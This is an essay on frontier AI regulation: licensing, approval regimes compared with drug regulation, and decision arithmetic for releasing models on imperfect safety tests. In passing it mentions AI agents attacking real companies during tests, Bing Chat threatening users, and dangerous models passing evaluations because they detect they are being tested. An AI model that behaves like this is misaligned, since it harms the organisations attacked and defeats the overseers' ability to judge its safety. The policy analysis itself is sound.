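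The argument that binding rules are premature depends mostly on the claim that a binding rule needs a measurable criterion. Carpenter and Ezell support this claim most carefully. They asked what conditions make approval regulation workable for medicines and whether frontier AI meets them. They found large gaps, but insist that none is an "impossibility result", because policy or changes in the industry could close them.

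An approval regulator first needs a product it can identify. A medicine is a particular molecule, and patients take the same one the company tested, so regulators can pool evidence from thousands of them. AI models keep changing because developers and customers retrain them or build them into new software. Officials would find it hard to say what counts as a new product and hard to pool evidence, since an incident involving one altered version of a model may reveal little about another. An unreleased model could also be dangerous if thieves copied it, whereas a failed drug candidate on a shelf poses little danger.

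*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by proposing that frontier AI laws cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A duty to guard model weights, for instance, would apply to the whole company, so nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model. But this does not help an official who has to approve or refuse a specific release.

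The regulator also needs to know which firms to regulate. Frontier AI comes closer to meeting this condition, because only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper methods could bring in many small developers with little capacity to comply. The companies that deploy a model may also not be the one that trained it, and they may add their own safeguards without the expertise or information to test them properly.

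In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan report that training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. These figures suggest that a licence would control any fixed level of capability only temporarily, for a few years at most by Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate. They do not show that a small firm can build the best current model, since the most capable models keep improving too.

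Frontier AI falls furthest short on measurable risk. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and regulators have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its frequency. Trials are large enough for ordinary statistics to work. With frontier AI, experts can name some possible disasters but can't assign them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may be other disasters that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming helps, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell, writing in 2024, consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation. Cyber tests have improved considerably since then, but the field still has no agreed pass mark.

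Officials must also be able to see that a company has done its tests. A drug company registers a new molecule with the regulator before trials begin, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in them. An AI developer can test a model privately and may never write up the results. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with American banking, where government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. They also show that drug regulation has flaws. Five years after the FDA approved a set of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

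Finally, officials need to detect companies that develop products without permission. Insurers, doctors and pharmacies make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine. A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs a large data centre, whose owner could report unusual use. Howard doubts that such runs would stay hard to hide, because people can train a model together by linking ordinary computers over the internet. However, the efforts he cited in 2023 were early, and the best open models then were weaker than GPT-4. A foreign developer outside the regulator's reach is a more immediate problem.

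Several of these conditions exist in medicine partly because laws created them. Regulators can see drug trials because companies have to register them. A legislature could also require AI developers to register their tests and data centres to report large training runs, but it cannot create a valid measure of catastrophic risk in the same way. The comparison with medicine is therefore a stronger argument against having a regulator judge whether a model is safe than against having one check whether a company has done its tests.

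### Safety in use

Narayanan and Kapoor object to more than the quality of today's tests. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, and a model asked to write the email has no access to that page. The model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails, which would make it useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

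McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering considers a system in the context where it will be used. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. People working on the safety of frontier AI more often ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

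Context matters more for some dangers than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mostly about misuse and that the argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The phishing example also depends on the model having little information about what it is being used for. An AI agent that spends hours exploring a company's network has much more information about what it is doing. No malicious user directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

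A law could take account of context by setting requirements for systems and for the companies that run them. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known opponents of licences, would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also want outsiders to lead red-teaming and use it to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They argue that developers have little incentive to do this work, which is a reason to doubt voluntary testing. A company that builds the best possible hacking set-up around its own model may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

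### Rules without a pass mark

A regulator could try to manage without a measure of safety by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The rod is equally strong whether or not a safety standard for it exists, but without a standard the carmaker has much less reason to trust it, and the commenter thinks using it would be foolish. On this view, the lack of a good test is a reason for caution.

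The reply addresses only part of the problem, because assigning the burden of proof does not determine how much evidence is enough. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, submits its virus results and its filter tests. If officials demand proof that no amateur could ever get dangerous help, Alder can never provide it, and the licensing requirement amounts to a ban. If they accept less, they have to specify how much evidence is enough, or companies with similar evidence may get different decisions.

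Events in the United States in 2026 show that the worry about arbitrary decisions is realistic. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House intervened in the release of Mythos although it had no specific power to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department required Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign users' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that officials also used the nominally voluntary framework created that month to shape the release terms of two powerful models.

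These cases support the claim that control becomes arbitrary when there is no criterion for applying it. But they weaken the conclusion that governments should therefore not legislate, because officials restricted models even though Congress had passed no frontier licensing law. Transformer blames these improvised restrictions on the absence of regulation. A statute could at least have specified who decides, on what evidence, and with what right of appeal.

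*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of model licensing, finds that neither free-speech protections nor equal-protection law would rule it out in the United States. Administrative law, which governs an agency's authority and how courts review it, and procedural due process present more difficulty. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. An agency that refused a licence out of general unease would probably struggle to defend its decision in court.

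Many binding duties, such as honest reporting of tests and incidents, avoid the problem because they require no safety score. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to turn into workable rules. But it recommends incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, because they let officials learn about risks and verify companies' claims without drastically increasing staff.

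Defenders of the original argument can answer that such duties risk being empty, because Alder could write a vague safety procedure, follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model. That is a serious objection to relying on these duties alone. But the information they produce may be what a later standard needs, so they have value even when they do not stop a release. The weakness of present tests is therefore a strong objection to legally binding pass marks, but a much weaker one to binding duties in general.

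### The harm a bad rule could do

Opponents of early rules warn of false assurance, regulatory capture, market concentration and the loss of open models. Their case rests mostly on reasoning and on evidence from other industries, because no country has run a licensing system for frontier AI long enough to measure the results.

False assurance occurs when people treat official approval as proof of safety and relax their own precautions. Carpenter and Ezell mention the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the idea of a safe model suits everyone involved. Companies could release models with confidence and would expect to be liable only if the guarantee failed.

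Even without licensing, a developer may falsely reassure its customers by announcing that its own tests found no serious risk. A government can also limit the damage from false assurance by stating what a test covered and leaving the company open to lawsuits. Anthropic now recommends that compliance with federal rules should not give companies immunity under state law. False assurance is therefore a strong reason against certifying a system as safe, but a weaker one against compulsory testing.

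Critics of licensing warn of capture, in which regulated companies gain control over the regulator or its rules, and point out that leading developers asked for licences themselves. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress in 2023 to create a licensing agency, and that Microsoft's president soon did much the same. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such lobbying itself a form of capture. Howard warns that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology.

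The lobbying suggests an attempt at regulatory capture, but a company might ask for licensing because it wants to exclude rivals, because it fears the technology, or for both reasons. Lighter rules are also vulnerable to capture. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would make compulsory a framework that the company described as similar to its own existing policy. Howard himself observes that policymakers who do not understand AI have little choice but to defer to industry, and he proposes building expertise in government. An improvised system may be the easiest to capture, because a company's treatment can depend on its relationship with whichever officials are in office.

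One worry is that binding rules would concentrate AI development in the few companies that could afford to comply. Kapoor and Narayanan expect several harms from this. If thousands of apps rely on one model, a single security flaw affects them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere. A handful of developers would also gain influence over public opinion. Howard is concerned that employees of the licensed companies could use the full model while everyone else had only a restricted version.

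Kapoor and Narayanan claim both that licences would concentrate the industry and that governments could not enforce them. These claims are in some tension, because an unenforceable rule would not keep many competitors out. Both could still hold in part if honest start-ups obeyed the rule and criminals and foreign states ignored it, which is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

The industry is also already concentrated. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the market for computing power and make exclusive deals that block new competitors. He recommends tools governments have used in other industries, such as banning discrimination between customers and, if necessary, breaking companies up. Exempting small developers would also help. But Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best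 in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them. A licensing agency might therefore come to prefer the concentration that its critics fear, and exempting small developers would not remove that incentive.

Of the harms that premature rules could cause, the loss of open models is the most closely tied to weak safety tests. Howard points out that an open model cannot come with the same guarantees as a closed one, even if both were trained identically, because users can retrain it. A law that demanded such guarantees would in effect ban open frontier models, and outside researchers could no longer examine them closely.

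Kapoor and Narayanan offer some historical evidence that openness can help defenders. Freely available tools that automatically search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years, and defenders have come to rely on them. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited joint research that found open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in the making of sexual images without consent. The software finding predates models that can take over a simulated company network, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

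A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, but Just Security, a journal of law and national security, stresses that no one can withdraw a model's weights once they are released. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that open models trail the most capable closed ones by only a few months, so blocking a release gains little time. They accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders longer to prepare. Even a few months could help a hospital that needs to repair its software.

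### Whether lighter oversight is tolerable meanwhile

Howard's answer in 2023 was "We have time". He cited a forecast by two analysts that gave transformative artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would reshape the world economy, less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Even if that forecast is correct, it does not show that the present risk is tolerable, because it concerns a far more powerful technology than AI that can break into poorly defended networks.

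Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on resilience, the capacity of society to withstand harm and recover from it. They would fund security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether the attacker uses a licensed model, a foreign one or no AI at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the longer essay behind this position, they make reducing uncertainty a central goal of policy and warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make matters worse.

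But they concede that the US government has done little of this work. They also expect a difficult transition, with serious risk to poorly defended institutions. They make a persuasive case for what governments should build, but a weaker case that lighter oversight is safe enough now, before anyone has built it.

Weak tests also undermine the case for waiting. If tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, they cannot show that the models already on sale pose a tolerable risk. Supporters of waiting have to rely on other evidence, such as the lack of an AI-caused catastrophe so far or the practical difficulty of making a weapon. That evidence comes from past models, and developers replace their models every few months. Advocates of licences cannot use weak tests to prove that the risk is intolerable, either. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning from lighter rules before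 adopting stricter ones, but they say this approach has a serious flaw if the worst harms come early, because a country might not be able to recover and apply the lesson.

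## What a weak test implies for release decisions

Doctors often have to act on a test they know is unreliable. They have a simple method for deciding when to follow the result and when to ignore it, and the same method works for decisions about releasing AI models. The numbers in the following example are invented, because nobody knows the error rates of real safety evaluations or what share of frontier models is dangerous.

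### A thousand releases

Suppose developers want to release 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. A test catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones.

| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 35 caught | 15 false clearances | 50 |
| Safe models | 95 false blocks | 855 rightly passed | 950 |

Failing the test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 27%, and passing lowers it to less than 2%. Most of the models that fail are still safe, so a developer could fairly complain that a failure proves little.

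Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and D the loss from blocking a safe one, including whatever good its users would have done with it. If officials block the models that fail, they prevent 35H of harm and lose 95D of benefit, which is worthwhile if H is more than about 2.7 times D. If they release the models that pass, they accept 15H of harm and gain 855D of benefit, which is worthwhile if H is less than 57 times D.

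Officials should therefore follow the test result only when releasing a dangerous model is between 2.7 and 57 times as bad as blocking a safe one. At lower ratios they should release every model, including those that fail, and at higher ratios they should release none.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, credit this approach to the medical researchers Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor with no test treats a patient if the chance of disease is above a single threshold. An imperfect test splits that threshold in two, and the doctor should follow the result only if the chance of disease lies between them. Even then, the test may not be worth running if it is expensive or harmful in itself. That caveat matters for AI as well, since models under test broke into real companies in 2026.

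### As the test gets worse

Now suppose the test catches only 30% of dangerous models and still fails 10% of safe ones. It catches 15 dangerous models and misses 35. Blocking the models that fail is worthwhile if H/D is above 6.3, and releasing those that pass is worthwhile if H/D is below 24.4.

If the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, it fails dangerous and safe models at the same rate, so its result doesn't help tell them apart. Both limits are then 19, the ratio of the 950 safe models to the 50 dangerous ones. Officials would do just as well to ignore the test and use that ratio.

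The table shows the best policy at several values of H/D.

| Dangerous models caught | H/D = 2 | H/D = 5 | H/D = 15 | H/D = 22 | H/D = 40 | H/D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Release all | Follow test | Follow test | Follow test | Follow test | Refuse all |
| 30% | Release all | Release all | Follow test | Follow test | Refuse all | Refuse all |
| 10% | Release all | Release all | Release all | Refuse all | Refuse all | Refuse all |

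As the test gets worse, the range of H/D values in which officials should follow it narrows from both ends and eventually disappears. For example, if H/D is 40, following the 30% test does as much harm as 1,495 false blocks, because it releases 35 dangerous models, each equivalent to 40 false blocks, and blocks 95 safe ones. Refusing every model does less harm, equivalent to 950 false blocks. If H/D is 10, following the same test does harm equivalent to 445 false blocks, which is less than releasing every model (500) or refusing every model (950).

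In the general formulas, p is the share of models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models the test catches, and f is the share of safe models it wrongly fails.

- Blocking the models that fail pays if H/D > (f / s) × (1 − p) / p.
- Releasing the models that pass pays if H/D < ((1 − f) / (1 − s)) × (1 − p) / p.

The last term, (1 − p) / p, is the odds that a model is safe before anyone tests it, which are 19 to 1 in the example. The error rates determine how far the two limits lie from those odds. The upper limit is 21 times the lower one for the 70% test and about 4 times for the 30% test, and the two are equal when s and f are the same. A better test therefore widens the range. A change in p, the share of dangerous models, moves both limits by the same proportion, so these multiples stay the same.

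An immature test is therefore not in itself a reason for either leniency or strictness. Someone who argues that developers should be free to release because the tests are poor must also believe that H/D is below the odds that a model is safe, while refusing releases for the same reason assumes that it is above them. In medicine, it sometimes makes sense to act without a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever alone justifies treating a child, because the disease can kill and the treatment is fairly cheap.

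### Estimating the two losses

Officials would need some idea of H and D to use these formulas, but one is easier to observe than the other. When a regulator approves a bad product, people may eventually trace the injuries to it. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to it. Nobody can identify the people a good product would have saved if a regulator had not blocked or delayed it. One critic estimated that the delay in bringing a heart drug to the United States caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, note that he used no rigorous statistical method.

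Critics of the FDA conclude that regulators will tend to be too strict. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* argues that mistakenly blocking a product, unlike mistakenly clearing one, does not naturally correct itself. AI regulators could instead be too lenient, because a blocked developer can complain loudly about its losses, while the future victims of a rare catastrophe don't know they will be victims.

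Experts can also weigh the losses inconsistently. De Rooij and colleagues found that doctors typically said they would treat tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20% to 50%, although calculations based on the harms put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harming a patient with unnecessary treatment than about harm from leaving the disease untreated. An AI official might have a similar bias, and its direction could depend on whether the law requires an official to sign an approval before a model is released or to step in to stop a release.

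### Unknown odds and small numbers

The example assumes that officials know 5% of models are dangerous. If the true figure were 0.5%, they should rely on the 70% test only when H/D is between about 28 and 597. If it were 20%, the range would be about 0.6 to 12, which doesn't overlap with the first. At an H/D of 20, officials should release every model if 0.5% are dangerous and refuse every model if 20% are.

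Officials may not need to know the exact share of models that are dangerous, however. If they could establish that it was between 2% and 10%, they should follow the 70% test whenever H/D was between 7 and 27. Rough evidence about this share could therefore be as valuable as a better test.

Sometimes officials cannot narrow the odds even that far. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) considers a regulator that learns nothing useful from a firm because the firm can invent its evidence. If the regulator knows the odds, it should approve fully or reject, depending on which is better on average. If it doesn't know them and judges each option by its worst outcome, it rejects any product that might be worse than what people already use. But if it wants to minimise the largest mistake critics could later hold against it, it approves in part, perhaps by letting the firm sell in a few places. With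 an H/D of 20, this last rule would open about 5% of the market.

Malladi's model helps explain why regulators delay or limit approval even when they are not waiting for new information. It is a weaker guide to what they should do, because the regulator in the model is protecting itself from criticism. Malladi also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the share of the market the product reaches, which may not be true of an AI model that a single user could use to make a pathogen.

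Frontier developers release a handful of major models a year. The two conditions hold for each release separately, so having few releases does not change them if officials care only about average results. But averages are less informative when there are few releases. If developers released ten models without any test, there would be a 60% chance that none was dangerous. A clean record over ten releases would therefore be weak evidence that the policy was sound.

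False clearances may also come in clusters. If dangerous models pass because they detect that they are being tested, several models trained in similar ways may pass for the same reason. The average could still be 15 false clearances per 1,000 releases, but a country that could recover from one disaster might not recover from three in a row, so its officials should be more cautious than the formulas imply.

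### When developers train to the test

Developers can change a test's error rates by training their models to pass it. Suppose they do this until the test catches only 5 of the 50 dangerous models, but also fails only 19 of the 950 safe ones. Blocking models that fail is now worthwhile if H/D is above 3.8, and releasing models that pass is worthwhile if H/D is below about 21. That upper limit was 57 before the training and would be 19 with no test at all, so a pass is now almost useless, though a failure is still informative. Officials who know about the training could keep blocking models that fail without treating a pass as evidence of safety.

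A developer can also run many tests and report only the good results. Malladi's fuller model allows for this by assuming that a firm can hide failed trials but cannot invent successes. Firms with better products spend less to produce each success and gain more from approval, so the regulator can infer something about a product from how much the firm is willing to spend on evidence. But a firm with a mediocre product may also have cheap trials or expect high sales, and the regulator can't distinguish it from a firm with a better product using the evidence alone. A rich AI company that can afford to repeat an evaluation hundreds of times poses the same problem.

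### Partial release

Besides approving or refusing a release, officials may be able to let a developer offer a model only through a monitored website or only to vetted customers. Suppose such restrictions prevent 80% of the harm from dangerous models and lose 30% of the benefit from safe ones. If officials have no useful test and restrict all 1,000 models, the total loss is 10H plus 285D. This is less than the loss from releasing everything if H/D is above about 7, and less than the loss from refusing everything if H/D is below about 67.

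With only two options and no useful test, officials had to switch from releasing everything to refusing everything at 19. A good intermediate option lets them avoid that all-or-nothing choice over a wide range of stakes. This helps only if the restrictions cut harm by a larger proportion than they cut benefit. If they cut both by half, officials who knew the odds would always do at least as well by releasing or refusing outright. Publishing a model's weights rules out the intermediate option.

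### Harm that no payment can repair

The formulas treat a dangerous release as being as bad as blocking some number of safe ones. This is reasonable when the danger is fraud that costs customers money, but harder to accept when it is a pandemic. If no benefit could make up for the harm, H/D would be infinite, and officials would have to refuse every model that had any chance of being dangerous, including those that passed a test, unless the test never missed a dangerous model.

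But blocking a safe model can also do irreparable harm. People might die because researchers didn't find a treatment in time, and a rule that gave infinite weight only to deaths caused by released models would be hard to defend. An alternative is to set a limit on the chance of disaster and choose the most beneficial policy within it. Suppose the limit is one false clearance for every 10,000 models submitted. If 5% of models are dangerous, the test must catch 99.8% of them. To show with 95% confidence that a test is this good, evaluators would have to run it on about 1,500 models already known to be dangerous, without a single miss.

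*Certified Safe* argues that approval regulation is particularly powerful in industries with an extremely low tolerance for risk. The arithmetic supports this, but when the stakes are very high and the test is weak, the power to refuse is valuable mainly because officials would refuse nearly every model.

### How a veto changes the testing

The discussion so far has treated the quality of the evidence as fixed, but developers pay for much of the testing and decide when to stop. *Certified Safe* predicts that approval regulation will encourage developers to produce better safety data, and Carpenter and Ezell make a similar argument. Formal models of drug approval only partly support this prediction.

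*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that gains from approval whether or not its product is good. An evaluator, such as a doctor or a regulator, gains from approval if the product is good and loses if it is bad. The firm pays for research, and both sides see the results as they arrive. If the results are good enough, the evaluator approves the product. If they are bad enough, the firm gives up, because further research would probably cost more than it was worth.

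Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

- The firm makes a single request, which the evaluator must accept or reject. The firm stops its research as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the evaluator to say yes.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. It demands a higher standard, but the firm gives up sooner when early results are poor.
- The evaluator commits to a standard before the research begins. It does best to choose a somewhat lower standard than it would demand case by case, because this encourages the firm to keep going.

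The single request produces the most false clearances and the fewest false blocks. Case-by-case demands produce the reverse, and a standard fixed in advance falls in between. In this model, false blocks include good products that firms abandon, so a regulator that counted only its refusals would miss many false blocks. A veto can therefore lead to more testing of promising products and less testing of doubtful ones.

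Both the firm and the evaluator do better with a standard fixed in advance than with case-by-case demands. This is an argument against improvised control of AI releases, but officials can only commit to a standard if they can define it.

The comparison with the single request depends on the cost of research. If research is free and delay does no harm, a standard fixed in advance gives the best result. But if research is expensive enough, society does better by leaving more power with the firm. Weak tests have much the same effect as expensive ones, because the firm needs more of them to reach the same confidence. The model might therefore seem to support lighter oversight while AI safety tests are poor.

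That conclusion is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. Even in the lightest arrangement Henry and Ottaviani consider, the evaluator who would suffer the harm can say no. A customer can decline to buy an AI model, but the victims of a pandemic or an attack on a hospital would have no choice. Henry and Ottaviani also count the firm's gains as a benefit to society and assume that research results are public and honest.

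In Carpenter and Ting's 2007 model, a firm knows some things about its product that the regulator doesn't. The firm can run another public experiment, apply for approval or withdraw. The regulator can deter the worst products but often cannot screen out those just below its standard, so it approves some bad products and rejects some good ones. It also has to interpret how long the firm has been testing. A small firm that keeps testing despite the expense seems confident in its product, so the regulator may become too lenient. A large firm can afford to keep testing a poor product, so the regulator learns less from its persistence.

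The model predicts that after long testing, false clearances will be less common among larger firms' products. Carpenter and Ting found support for this in FDA data, using serious label changes and withdrawals abroad as signs of a mistaken approval. For short testing the model predicts the reverse, but the evidence was much weaker, with a clear result in only one sample of 18 drugs. They did not test the predictions about false blocks, because it is almost impossible to know which of the drugs rejected everywhere should have been approved.

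A rule can also change how companies behave toward one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In one case, a low safety minimum for the second company made the final product less safe than no rule at all. This result is theoretical and uses no data on real companies, but it means legislators cannot assume that a weak standard will do no harm.

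## Whether waiting leads to better rules

A government that distrusts today's safety tests could wait for them to improve before legislating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems are gaining abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend which risk to take.

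AI companies have faced a smaller version of the same dilemma. In 2025 several of them could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards instead of waiting for proof. But a legislature usually takes much longer to repeal a law than a company takes to drop a needless safeguard.

### The value of keeping options open

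A family moving to an unfamiliar city may rent for a year before buying a house, so that they can learn which district suits them before making a purchase that is expensive to undo. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". If the family learns nothing during the year, they have paid the rent for no benefit.

The same reasoning applies to a law. Let r be the chance of serious harm during the delay, e the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and H the size of the harm. Let q be the chance that the rule is wrong, and L the cost of being stuck with a wrong rule. Acting now pays if

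r × e × H > q × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 2%, e is 30%, q is 50% and L is $10 billion. The left side is 0.006 × H and the right side is $5 billion, so acting now is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than about $833 billion. A severe pandemic could cost more than that, but a few attacks on hospitals would not.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, reduces the cost of a mistake. The table shows the effect if the clause cuts L to $2 billion, and two complications.

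| Situation | Expected cost of acting early ($ billion) | Harm above which acting pays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 833 |
| Sunset clause cuts L to 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 167 |
| Sunset clause, but the rule prevents only 15% of the harm | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 333 |
| No sunset clause, and a later rule would still have a 40% chance of being wrong | (0.5 − 0.4) × 10 = 1 | 167 |

The third row accounts for companies that delay spending on compliance because they expect the law to lapse. A sunset clause helps only if the legislature would let a bad law expire, and a deadlocked legislature might let a good one expire too.

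The last row matters most for the argument about immature tests. In the basic formula, a government that waits always gets the rule right. If the delay only lowers the chance of a mistake from 50% to 40%, waiting is worth a fifth as much as the formula gives. Supporters of waiting have to show that legislators will learn something useful in the meantime. So far, tests of hacking ability have improved, but evaluation awareness has made other testing harder.

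The formula leaves out the ordinary cost of complying with a good rule. If that cost were $1 billion during the delay, the limit in the basic case would rise to $1,000 billion.

### Economic models of learning about a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. Each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

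In this model, a sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much it would then lose. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. The best policy is therefore gradual adoption, beginning with the sectors where the technology could do the least damage.

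Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, that it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, that chance falls to about 8%. Half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

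Society should adopt a better technology more slowly because faster growth makes a later disaster more damaging, and a society that expects to become much richer loses relatively little by starting a few years late. The opposite holds in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve matters by letting low-damage sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt it and barring the others from using it until a set date. To do this, the regulator needs at least a rough idea of which sectors are low-damage.

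The model therefore supports delaying use of the technology, and a government might need an early law to make companies wait. Option value applies to releases as well as laws, and it favours delaying whichever is harder to undo. A legislature can amend a statute, though often slowly, but nobody can recall an AI model's weights once they are published.

However, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also studies the case in which society discovers harms only by using the technology.

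A numerical version of Gans's model shows how much the case for early use depends on learning and on being able to withdraw the technology. Suppose there are two periods, the second counting for 90% as much as the first. Using the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. Without any learning, using it is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it, this limit rises to about 39%, because the information justifies some expected loss in the first period. If nobody can withdraw it, immediate full use is best only when the chance of harm is below about 15%. Above that, the government should start on a smaller scale or not at all.

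Gans's assumption suits some AI risks better than others. A company can watch how fraudsters use a model on its own website and then change the model or take it down. If a model helped someone engineer a pandemic, the evidence of harm would be the pandemic itself, and withdrawing the model would not end it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, combines limited use with official approval. In its model, developers are more optimistic than the regulator about the risks. A tax equal to the harm a product causes would work if everyone agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it releases too much too soon. A tax on expected harm would have to vary with each developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe, so developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

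Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the product to a small group of users, studies the results, and then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a limited trial, although Anthropic ran it voluntarily.

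The recommendation depends on three assumptions: harm grows with the number of users, the trial produces useful information, and withdrawal ends the harm. All three are doubtful for an AI model that could help a single user make a pathogen. If a release cannot be reversed, the trial has no role in the analysis, and the regulator allows products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, judging by the evidence it already has.

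Economists' policy conclusions have also shifted with their assumptions. In a 2023 version of the paper, the same three economists found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough. They also found that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal when testing was cheap. In separate work on regulating innovation, Gans finds that liability after harm occurs works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what a company can pay, which is the usual worry about AI catastrophes.

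### Evidence that developers hold

In these models, the regulator sees new evidence as time passes or as the technology is used. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. A legislature that refused to act until it understood such failures could wait indefinitely.

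Companies may also avoid creating evidence of risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can help the other side in a lawsuit. Unless the law requires companies to record risks, a cautious company has a reason not to write them down, so the lack of evidence may be partly a result of the lack of rules.

A quiet period is also not always as reassuring as it is in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. The successful flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

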